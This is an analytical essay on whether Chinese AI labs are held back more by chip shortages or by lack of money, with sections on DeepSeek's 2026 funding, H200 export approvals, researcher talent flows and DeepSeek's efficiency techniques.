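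The labs have an interest in blaming chips, and visiting Americans may pass the message on to the officials who set export controls. Some of the people Graylin met in July went further, arguing that the controls make AI less safe because labs that are short of chips cut corners on testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips have a reason to say it either way. Graylin, who is less alarmed, thinks labs still want better chips but have reorganised around the shortage, with much of the burden now falling on the engineers who adapt models to Chinese hardware.

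Job postings are useful evidence of which chips labs use, since a lab that advertises for skills it doesn't need wastes its own time. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines the openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba in June. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its main system for serving models, using CUDA and a software library that works only with Nvidia chips. In another posting, it gave priority to people with experience of the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips. Zhipu said in a posting that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, probably between a hundredth and a tenth of the size of Zhipu's largest.

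Wu and colleagues conclude from these and similar postings that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to serve models but rarely for pre-training, the long first stage of training, unless the model is small. They conclude that labs also use domestic chips in the later stages of training. These conclusions are a best guess, because a posting shows which chips a lab works with but not how many it has. The researchers also found nothing about renting chips abroad, which a company may prefer not to advertise.

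Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware, according to Blablová and Rahman. By July 2026 Chinese chips had passed half of the domestic market, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. DeepSeek and Zhipu are reportedly developing data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips. If either company pre-trains its next flagship model there, domestic chips will be considerably more useful to the labs than they are now.

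## Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of chips

A chip count can't show whether a lab is short of money or short of chips. The best evidence comes from periods when the supply of one changed and the other did not. There have been four since the start of 2025: Tencent ran short of chips while it had cash, the US approved Nvidia's H200 for China but China kept most of them out, DeepSeek raised a huge sum, and Chinese technology shares crashed.

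### Tencent in 2025

The big listed internet groups still had plenty of cash in 2025, but Tencent's capex fell after a short rise at the end of 2024. Rhodium Group blames the chip shortage and conflicting signals in American export policy. Alibaba also had a profitable older business, but it can produce its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, and its capex did not fall as Tencent's did. By the survivors test, the company that depended less on imported chips did better.

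The three companies then spent more when chip supply improved. SMIC made more chips in 2026, and the companies' capex in the first half of the year was higher than analysts had expected in January.

This is fairly good evidence that chips were holding back Tencent's spending, though it rests only on Rhodium Group's interpretation. It is weaker evidence that chips were holding back Tencent's models. Tencent may have switched from buying chips to renting them, as its large lease from Oracle suggests, and rent doesn't count as capex. If so, its AI spending fell by less than its capex did. But a rich company that rents chips abroad because it can't buy them at home is still working around a chip shortage.

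### The H200

From December 2025 to May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as its H100 and has more memory. If most of the 879,000 chips were H200s, the approvals covered computing power equal to almost a third of China's total at the end of 2025.

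In mid-July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each of them to buy (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect the market for Chinese chips. Regulators allowed shipments to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the city can't power them.

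A shortage of money can't explain the delay. Epoch AI's work on the Supermicro smuggling case equates $3.2 billion with 180,000 H100-equivalents, or about $17,800 each. At that price, 10,000 H200s cost about $180 million, or 2 percent of Tencent's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026.

Beijing's restrictions don't show that the labs had enough chips. Officials may want a lab to do without a chip that is worth far more to it than its price, and the companies took delivery when they were allowed to. The H200 deliveries can't yet settle the response test, because chips that arrived in August will mostly affect models released in 2027.

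### DeepSeek's money

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. It raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Jiemian News' *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Tencent contributed about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its investment arm contributed about 5 billion. Six other companies and private investment firms contributed the rest, and no government fund is listed as an investor.

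Capital looks cheap for DeepSeek by the price test. Outside investors paid about 30 billion yuan for roughly 9 percent of a company whose models bring in about $0.5 billion a year. The revenue figure is from Rhodium Group, as reported in Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026).

In July a transcript of Liang's meeting with potential investors began to circulate. The meeting took place in May, before the round closed, and lasted nearly four hours, according to Feng (2026) in the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, published the full text in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) but had no recording to check it against. Software transcribed the speech and AI edited the result without separating the speakers, and Huxiu warns that names and numbers may be wrong. In one passage, Liang seems to compare DeepSeek's models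 with one as large as "AI", probably a garbled company name.

ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the transcript, contains the claims that matter most here:

- DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 "H" chips, probably H100s, and most of it arrived in the month or two before the meeting.
- Training a model as large as the biggest current ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. This does not include research.
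- DeepSeek should buy as many chips as it can get at a reasonable price, and would ideally spend the new money within half a year.
- The gap with the United States is mainly one of resources. There is almost no gap in people.

The chip numbers are at least consistent with other evidence. Liang treats four Huawei chips as equal to one GB300, and the chips' ratings for arithmetic speed imply a ratio of about five to one. A forger could have looked up those ratings, so the similarity doesn't prove the figures are authentic.

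Liang was asking investors for money, so he had a reason to tell them that DeepSeek lacked only resources and that his people were as good as anyone's. He had less reason to overstate how many chips a large model needs, since a higher number made DeepSeek's task look harder.

### What "can't afford" means

Liang's best-known remark from the meeting appears in English as "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted it in November as evidence of a shortage of money. The phrase in the Chinese transcript, 训不起, means that DeepSeek lacks the resources to train such a model. It usually implies a lack of money, but it can cover other resources. Liang follows it with chip counts and gives no prices. Elsewhere in the transcript he says that DeepSeek can't scale up because it lacks computing power.

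He does complain about money at one point, saying that DeepSeek can't pay for the high-quality data labelling that American labs buy. That may have been true in May, before the 50 billion yuan arrived, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek could afford after June.

A GB300 provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so at $17,800 per H100-equivalent it costs about $44,000, including its share of the server. Fifty thousand of them cost roughly $2.2 billion, or 30 percent of the round. The cluster would use up the whole round only if the price reached $148,000 a chip.

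The Huawei 950 seems to have no public price, but Liang says in the transcript that Huawei's large 950 system can replace Nvidia's at a price that is not much higher. If four Huawei chips cost 20 percent more than one GB300, each costs about $13,000 and 200,000 cost $2.6 billion. Liang would also write off Huawei chips over three years at most, compared with five for Nvidia chips, because the Huawei chips' power use makes them uneconomic sooner.

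Experiments and serving also need chips. A simple assumption is that experiments need a second cluster of the same size. DeepSeek's serving needs are modest. Liang says the company sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, so annual revenue of $0.5 billion corresponds to about $0.4 billion of serving chips. The table also adds one third for buildings, power and networks, which is a guess.

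| | Nvidia GB300 | Huawei 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Price per chip | $44,000 | $13,000 |
| Training cluster | $2.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Cost of that cluster per year of use | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Second cluster for experiments | $2.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Serving chips | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Buildings, power and networks | $1.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
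| Total purchase | $6.4 billion | $7.5 billion |

DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round would cover the Nvidia version and almost exactly cover the Huawei version, though the result could change if the prices are off by a quarter. DeepSeek would need a much larger serving budget to match OpenAI's even split between research and serving, and about ten times its current revenue to recover the cost in ten months. But since June, it has had enough money to pay for one model of the largest current size.

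DeepSeek could not easily get the chips. Nvidia can't sell GB300s in China, so DeepSeek would have to rent them abroad, which the November rule on remote access restricts, or buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs, the version better suited to training, this year. The Huawei order would take more than 60 percent of them. Huxiu's summary of the transcript mentions 16,000 Huawei 950s for DeepSeek, 8 percent of what Liang says one training cluster needs.

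The money from the round could in principle buy about 415,000 H100-equivalents, 20 times what DeepSeek had in May. Liang told investors that he wanted to buy chips quickly because that was better than leaving the money in the bank. The round eased DeepSeek's budget limit far more than any easing of its chip ration, so chips are very probably its binding constraint for now.

Two of Liang's other remarks also suggest a shortage of chips rather than money. He says DeepSeek could nearly double its revenue by doubling its prices, because few customers would leave, but it chooses not to. A company desperate for money would be more tempted to raise prices, although rivals might undercut it. Liang also plans to buy Huawei chips that, under the assumptions in the table, cost about twice as much per year of use as Nvidia's. That looks like the premium a lab pays when it can't buy enough of the chip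 it prefers. But he says he wants to help Huawei develop its software, which may explain part of the premium.

The money would not last, though. Suppose the largest models need three times as much compute each year, in line with the growth of the world's stock in 2025, and the price of compute falls 30 percent a year. If DeepSeek keeps its old chips and buys only the additional ones it needs, the training cluster would cost $2.2 billion in the first year, $3.1 billion in the second and $6.5 billion in the third. The total of $11.8 billion, which excludes experiments, is 1.6 times the funding round. Liang estimates that DeepSeek's cash flow would turn positive only at about $1 billion of annual revenue, so its customers would not cover the shortfall soon.

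### The stock market crash

Chinese technology shares fell steeply in the second half of 2026, while demand for chips kept growing. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell 43 percent from late July, according to the New York Times figures that Stan cites. ChinaTechNews' *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) puts the peak on June 30 and the fall at nearly 40 percent by mid-October. The crash wiped out about $480 billion of market value, according to a Reuters estimate in The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026).

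Investors doubted demand for AI, and traders also cited high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment. None of this made it harder for the labs to get chips, so the crash was almost purely a financial shock.

Chip buying has held up so far. Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reported that shares in the Chinese chip designers Hygon and Cambricon had fallen more than 40 percent from their July highs. But in the first nine months of the year, Hygon's revenue rose 57.6 percent and Cambricon's 106.8 percent, and growth was only a little slower in the third quarter, while the shares were falling.

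These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Customers usually order chips months before the sale appears in a company's accounts, so third-quarter revenue partly reflects decisions made in the spring. Hygon's advance payments from customers fell from 2 billion yuan at the start of the year to 12 million by the end of September, while its inventory rose 39 percent. Hygon calls the inventory strategic stockpiling, but the two changes could also mean that new orders are slowing. The fourth-quarter accounts should show which explanation is right.

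The shock is also easy to exaggerate. The STAR 50 had risen about 75 percent between April and June, so a 43 percent fall from the peak takes it back to about its level at the start of April (1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 1). In late October the index still traded at around 100 times its companies' past earnings, compared with about 30 for the American Nasdaq 100. Any company that can find buyers can still raise money cheaply by selling shares at such prices.

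The problem may be finding buyers for shares. Reuters expected the losses to slow fund-raising by technology companies, and the fund manager Hong Hao predicted that many planned listings would stop. DeepSeek was lucky to close its round within weeks of the peak. Labs that had counted on a listing in late 2026 may be much worse off, and the effect on their models would not be visible before 2027.

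### Why analysts disagree

Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's study of AI financing, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, according to Stan. The best argument for his view is that all of China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8 percent of what the companies in Rhodium Group's survey plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about $105 billion.

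AI use in China is enormous but brings in little money. Huxiu, drawing on the Rhodium Group study, says that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 200 million daily users and earns less than 1 million yuan a day, or under 0.005 yuan per user. ByteDance's video app Douyin, China's version of TikTok, earns more than 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. A standard task mostly costs $0.04 to $0.50 on leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the best Claude models. Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its November stock-market listing. That is about 11 times DeepSeek's record round.

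But a shortage of chips may cause much of the revenue gap. A lab with weaker models has to charge less, and a lab without spare chips can't serve more customers. Liang made DeepSeek's revenue forecast for this year conditional on getting more chips. If he is right, better access to chips would also bring in money, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap, because Chinese companies have competed on price since well before the current shortage and few Chinese consumers pay for chatbots.

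Wang appears to disagree with Wright, writing that the supply of funding "is not the binding constraint". She is discussing the growth of China's whole AI industry, including robots and business software, to explain why American limits on investment in China would change little. She thinks Chinese AI companies mainly need customers abroad, because they produce more than the home market can absorb. This is close to Wright's view, since a company without paying customers also has no revenue. They differ over who will cover the losses. Wang expects Beijing to keep funding the industry, while Rhodium Group expects state money to keep going to chip factories rather than labs, which would leave the labs dependent on a stock market that has just crashed.

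The state's record so far supports Rhodium Group on the labs and Wang on the wider industry.

Epoch AI puts most weight on compute, but this doesn't settle whether labs are short of money or chips. Some of its best evidence is about spending, such as Anthropic's large lead over MiniMax and Zhipu, and a lab short of either money or chips will spend little on compute. Wright could therefore accept Epoch AI's findings without changing his mind.

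Much of the remaining disagreement is about who faces which shortage. After June, DeepSeek has cash but needs chips, as Tencent did in 2025. A typical AI start-up is short of money, since its founders accept personal liability for repaying investors, which few would do if money were easy to find. Both shortages matter for the national build-out, and Rhodium Group itself names chip shortages as well as financing among the limits on capex.

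*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December study by two other Rhodium Group analysts, estimates how much more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under different American policies. Strictly enforcing rules against smuggling and remote access, and ending H200 sales, would double the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030, the ratio would depend mainly on Chinese chip production, rising to 17 if production grew slowly and falling to 5 if it grew quickly.

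Wright's long-run claim is most plausible if Chinese chip production grows quickly. Chips would then become easier to buy just as labs had to pay for larger clusters, and money would become the limit. If production grows slowly, a rich Chinese lab could still be waiting for chips in 2030. The dispute over money therefore depends heavily on how quickly Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT will expand production, which few people arguing about finance discuss in detail.

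Events in 2027 will be harder to interpret than those of the past two years, because money and chips are now both getting scarcer. Tencent and Alibaba warned in November that the new American limits on renting chips would slow their AI growth, and the crash may make it harder for them and the start-ups to raise money. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, advocates of either explanation will be able to cite that as evidence. It would be good evidence for Wright if companies cut capital spending while chips were available to them, and good evidence against him if companies that still wanted chips accumulated cash.

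## Talent: where researchers train, move and stay, and how far skill replaces chips

Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that China was hardly behind the United States in talent. If he is right, Chinese labs could try to make up for a shortage of chips with skill. Counts of researchers mostly support him, but they are a poor guide to the small group of people who have run the largest training projects.

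### Where top researchers train and work

The best-known counts use NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo sampled papers that the conference accepted in 2019, looked up where each author had studied and worked, and treated the country of the first degree as the author's origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

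| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Share of China-educated authors who are in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Differences of a few percentage points mean little. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share in 2022 at 42 percent, not 46. The earlier editions used small random samples, while Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang relied on career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference and found a smaller Chinese lead, with 37 percent of authors in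 Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones.

The table shows that almost all of the 14-point rise in China's share came from China-educated authors who worked in China. They made up 26 percent of all authors in 2022 (46 percent times 57 percent) and 39 percent in 2025. About half of that increase came from China educating a larger share of the authors, and half from keeping a larger share of those it educated. Authors with a first degree from elsewhere made up only about 2 points of China's 41 percent share in 2025. China offers foreign researchers special visas and grants, but few have come, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026).

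The United States still benefits most from migration. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These appear to be cumulative totals rather than yearly flows, because they roughly equal the number of sampled researchers who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. China's loss would therefore include people who left 20 years ago.

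### Many good researchers, few with experience of the largest runs

A NeurIPS paper is good evidence that someone can do research but weak evidence that they can run a frontier training project. Counting these papers may also overstate China's strength, according to The Economist, because Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive labs that publish less. Google ranked first among the institutions where the NeurIPS researchers worked in 2022, but in 2025 Peking University ranked first and Tsinghua second. Part of that change could be due to Google's researchers publishing less, and neither university trains models on anything like Google's scale.

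MacroPolo's 2022 edition separated the top 20 percent of researchers from the top 2 percent, where the United States led "far and away." The top 2 percent is closer to the group that matters for leading in frontier AI, although the ranking is based on papers instead of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 150 times as much compute for Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3. Most of the people who have kept a run as large as Grok 4's from failing work for the American companies that own clusters of that size.

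China has far more active AI researchers overall than the United States, 51,000 against 14,000, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). But 47 percent of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

Chinese labs recruit heavily from that young pool. Wu and colleagues found that technical job postings required a minimum of 5.5 years of experience on average at American labs and 1.6 at Chinese labs. Without campus postings, which they counted as requiring no experience, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years and the American average stays at 5.5. Campus recruitment made up nearly a fifth of the Chinese labs' open engineering roles, and ByteDance's Top Seed programme is for current students and recent graduates.

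The postings for students are mild evidence that people with ten years of relevant experience are scarce in China, because a lab that could easily hire such people would probably hire more of them. Other factors could also explain the postings. Liang says DeepSeek hires on ability instead of experience, and the Chinese government presses employers and universities to recruit on campus. In the United States, guidance on age discrimination may discourage labs there from reserving jobs for new graduates.

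### Pay

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. Their counterparts at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month over 14 monthly payments, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

In the model of a lab with a budget and a chip ration, the lab hires until the last researcher adds as much per dollar as anything else it could buy. Low pay for junior researchers therefore means either that good ones are plentiful or that each adds less because chips are scarce. In neither case would junior researchers be the binding input.

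The market for senior people is tighter. Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them, according to Stan. The state also competes through the Qiming Plan, which aims to bring researchers back from abroad. The Economist reports that the plan offers salaries above 700,000 yuan, plus research grants and help with housing. DeepSeek's salary range for juniors starts at about the same level, so recruits to the plan must be drawn largely by the grants and the job itself.

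### Who stays in America and who goes back

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Among those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

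Of the ten who left, two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot later built Kimi K3, the Chinese model with the best claim to have caught up with American ones. The 87 percent retention rate doesn't reflect Yang's influence, because it counts each of the hundred researchers equally.

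Returning is more common among younger researchers. The Economist found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree who had gone home rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) counts 31 scientists across all fields who returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, more than half of them from the United States. Chinese companies recruit actively, and Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

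American policy probably pushes some researchers the same way. Since 2018 Chinese students have faced long visa delays, and a 2020 proclamation barred some graduate students. Last year Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. The NeurIPS data may not show the effects of recent rules yet, because many authors chose where to study years ago.

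Beijing is also trying to keep its best people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with technology export rules. Such measures may keep a few valuable people and companies in China, but they could also discourage founders from returning, and researchers who can't travel learn less from colleagues abroad.

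### DeepSeek's authors

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution have made the most detailed study of a Chinese lab's staff. Their first paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Hoover's June 2026 update covers seven papers.

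| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Authors on every paper (the "key team") | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations have apparently never studied or worked abroad. The key team also seems stable. If 31 people are on all of the first five papers and 31 are on all seven, they are the same people. Some may still have left, because papers can list former staff.

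Some of the OpenAlex profiles are probably wrong, most likely because the catalogue merged people with the same name. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current employers, and shows Liang Wenfeng moving repeatedly between China and the United States. Such errors would add foreign experience that DeepSeek's staff don't have, so the true home-grown share is probably higher than 53.5 percent. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

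The same problem affects the study's claims about the talent America loses. The update reports that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China and treats this as a failure of American retention. But everyone in the sample wrote papers for a Chinese company, so most of them were bound to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang measured retention much better by starting with people in America and counting who left.

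Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press suggested. The median author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for OpenAI's o1 team. The median for DeepSeek's key team was 501, and its later rise to 681 partly reflects citations of DeepSeek's own papers. Strong publication records therefore don't explain the lab's success very well. Its staff seem to have learned to train large models mainly by doing it there.

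### What Chinese efficiency methods save

DeepSeek's designs are the clearest case of skill standing in for chips. Three of them save different things.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory. A language model writes text one token at a time, and at each step it compares the new token with all earlier ones. It makes the comparison many times in parallel, in separate "heads". For each earlier token, each head stores a key, which the model uses to judge relevance, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each key and value contains 128 numbers, so the standard design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's version works as follows:

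1. A learned matrix compresses the token's representation into 512 numbers.
2. The model stores only those, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position.
3. When a head needs its key and value, other learned matrices recover them from the 512 numbers.

This cuts the numbers stored per token in each layer from 32,768 to 576, a factor of 57. Over V3's 61 layers, with two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. But few rivals still used the standard design by then. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model lets groups of 16 heads share keys and values, which would take 2,048 numbers per layer, so DeepSeek's memory advantage over a good competitor was about 3.6-fold.

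A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token than an ordinary "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 splits most of its layers into 256 small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and selects the best eight, and the model adds their outputs to that of one expert that every token uses. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. If some experts get too many tokens, DeepSeek lowers their scores slightly until the load evens out.

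Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The largest Llama 3.1 model, a dense one with 405 billion parameters and broadly similar test results, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than eleven times as many. V3's mixture-of-experts design explains only part of that gap, since DeepSeek also used different data and training methods. All 671 billion parameters must still fit in memory, and chips must constantly send tokens to experts held on other chips, so the design suits Chinese chips less well than one would expect from the operation count alone.

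Sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V3.2 models, reduces the arithmetic needed for long texts. A small component that uses little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the full comparison runs only on the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 50 at the end of a 100,000-token text. The total saving is smaller because the model still has to score every earlier token, but DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the method.

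These are impressive engineering, and two of them mainly reduce the compute needed to serve models, which frees chips for research. But DeepSeek published all three, so American labs can use them too. Mixtures of experts were an American idea, and Google researchers published a large-scale version in 2017. If both sides adopt a method that halves the compute they need, a tenfold gap in chips is still tenfold.

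### Can innovation and copying close a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI applied that reasoning to three ways a lab short of compute might catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and distillation. It thinks distillation helps most, because distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold. But distillation is mainly a way of getting data, so only Epoch AI's case against the other two is relevant to talent.

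A chip shortage encourages labs to look for savings, and a lab with small runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing most new ideas takes experiments, which need chips. Some inventions bring larger gains at larger scale, as the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) did. Rich labs can also hire talented people away from poor ones. Google and OpenAI came up with the Transformer, the laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models.

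Epoch AI agrees that copying happens fast. Within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to its accuracy, scoring 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. The team may have used about half the compute. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. But followers must still run their own training, which might take three months, and economists' estimates of how much firms gain from each other's research are modest. By one estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when similar firms raise their research spending by 10 percent. Leaders can also copy followers. Epoch AI concludes that poor labs probably can't make up for a tenfold gap.

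The best evidence against this is that Chinese labs have stayed closer to the leaders than a tenfold gap in compute would suggest. Suppose leaders and followers both triple their compute every year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. Each lab's effective compute then grows ninefold a year, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips and all of its methods would match the leader's current model after ln 10 / ln 9 ≈ 1.05 years, or nearly 13 months. The measured lag is about four to eight months, which on the same assumptions corresponds to an effective gap of only two- to fourfold. If methods improved sixfold a year, the expected lag would be just under ten months and the effective gap about three- to sevenfold.

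So something is making up for part of the missing compute. It could be skill or distillation, or the real gap could be smaller than tenfold, since that figure leaves out ByteDance and Alibaba. The calculation also overstates how well the followers are doing if their true lag is longer than the measured one. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's view that the available shortcuts shrink the gap several-fold without closing it, and skill could still matter a good deal.

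Copying may also favour followers more than Epoch AI allows, because a leader has less to learn from a follower than the follower has to learn from it. But Chinese labs publish their methods while the leading American labs keep many of theirs secret, so the leaders can easily learn the followers' ideas. Researchers often take secret methods with them when they move. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says a returning researcher brings "tacit knowledge", such as a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. A few returnees from a leading lab could spare a Chinese lab many failed experiments.

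### Skill as a product of compute

Researchers learn to train large models by doing it. Suppose a lab's effective research labour is L = N × h(E), where N is the number of researchers and h is their skill, which rises with the number of large experiments E that they have run. Extra chips then raise output directly and also allow more experiments, which makes the researchers better at the next project. Rationing chips lowers the lab's compute and, after some years, its skill. An analyst who saw the lab only at that later stage might conclude that it needed better people, when its staff were inexperienced because they had lacked compute.

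DeepSeek's history fits this account. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the 2022 export controls, so DeepSeek's young staff could practise on hardware that few Chinese universities or start-ups had. Yang Zhilin's career suggests that people can also gain such skill elsewhere and bring it home. If skill comes mostly from a lab's own experiments, people with frontier experience will remain scarce in China for as long as chips do, but if people can easily bring it with them, a modest number of returnees could ease the shortage much sooner.

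AI agents link compute and talent more directly, because a lab can now use compute to do research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, well above a junior researcher's salary at OpenAI and at least three times a junior researcher's salary at DeepSeek. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower.

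METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In April Epoch AI had called the research gains from AI possibly noticeable but not game-changing and expected that to change within a few years, but METR's figures suggest the change is already under way.

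Agents probably help labs with many chips much more than labs with few. In the earlier example, the two labs had equal numbers of researchers, but the leader had one unit of chips and the follower 0.1. Suppose a unit of chips running agents does the work of five units of researchers, and each lab gives a fifth of its chips to agents.

| Change in output | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
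| Leader | +14% | +33% |
| Follower | −18% | +2% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the follower does better without agents, since it already has more researchers than its chips can keep busy. Even at an elasticity of 2, it gains almost nothing from them. China's large supply of researchers is therefore worth less if rivals can generate research labour from chips. Human engineers still have an advantage in some work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to serve models, an area where Chinese labs have had some of their best results.

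### The four tests applied to researchers

Judged by pay, ordinary research talent is not scarce in China. DeepSeek pays its junior staff about half what American labs do, even after adjusting for differences in the cost of living, and Chinese labs recruit many people from universities. Share awards and Beijing's reported travel advice suggest that the labs and the state value a smaller group of people far more highly.

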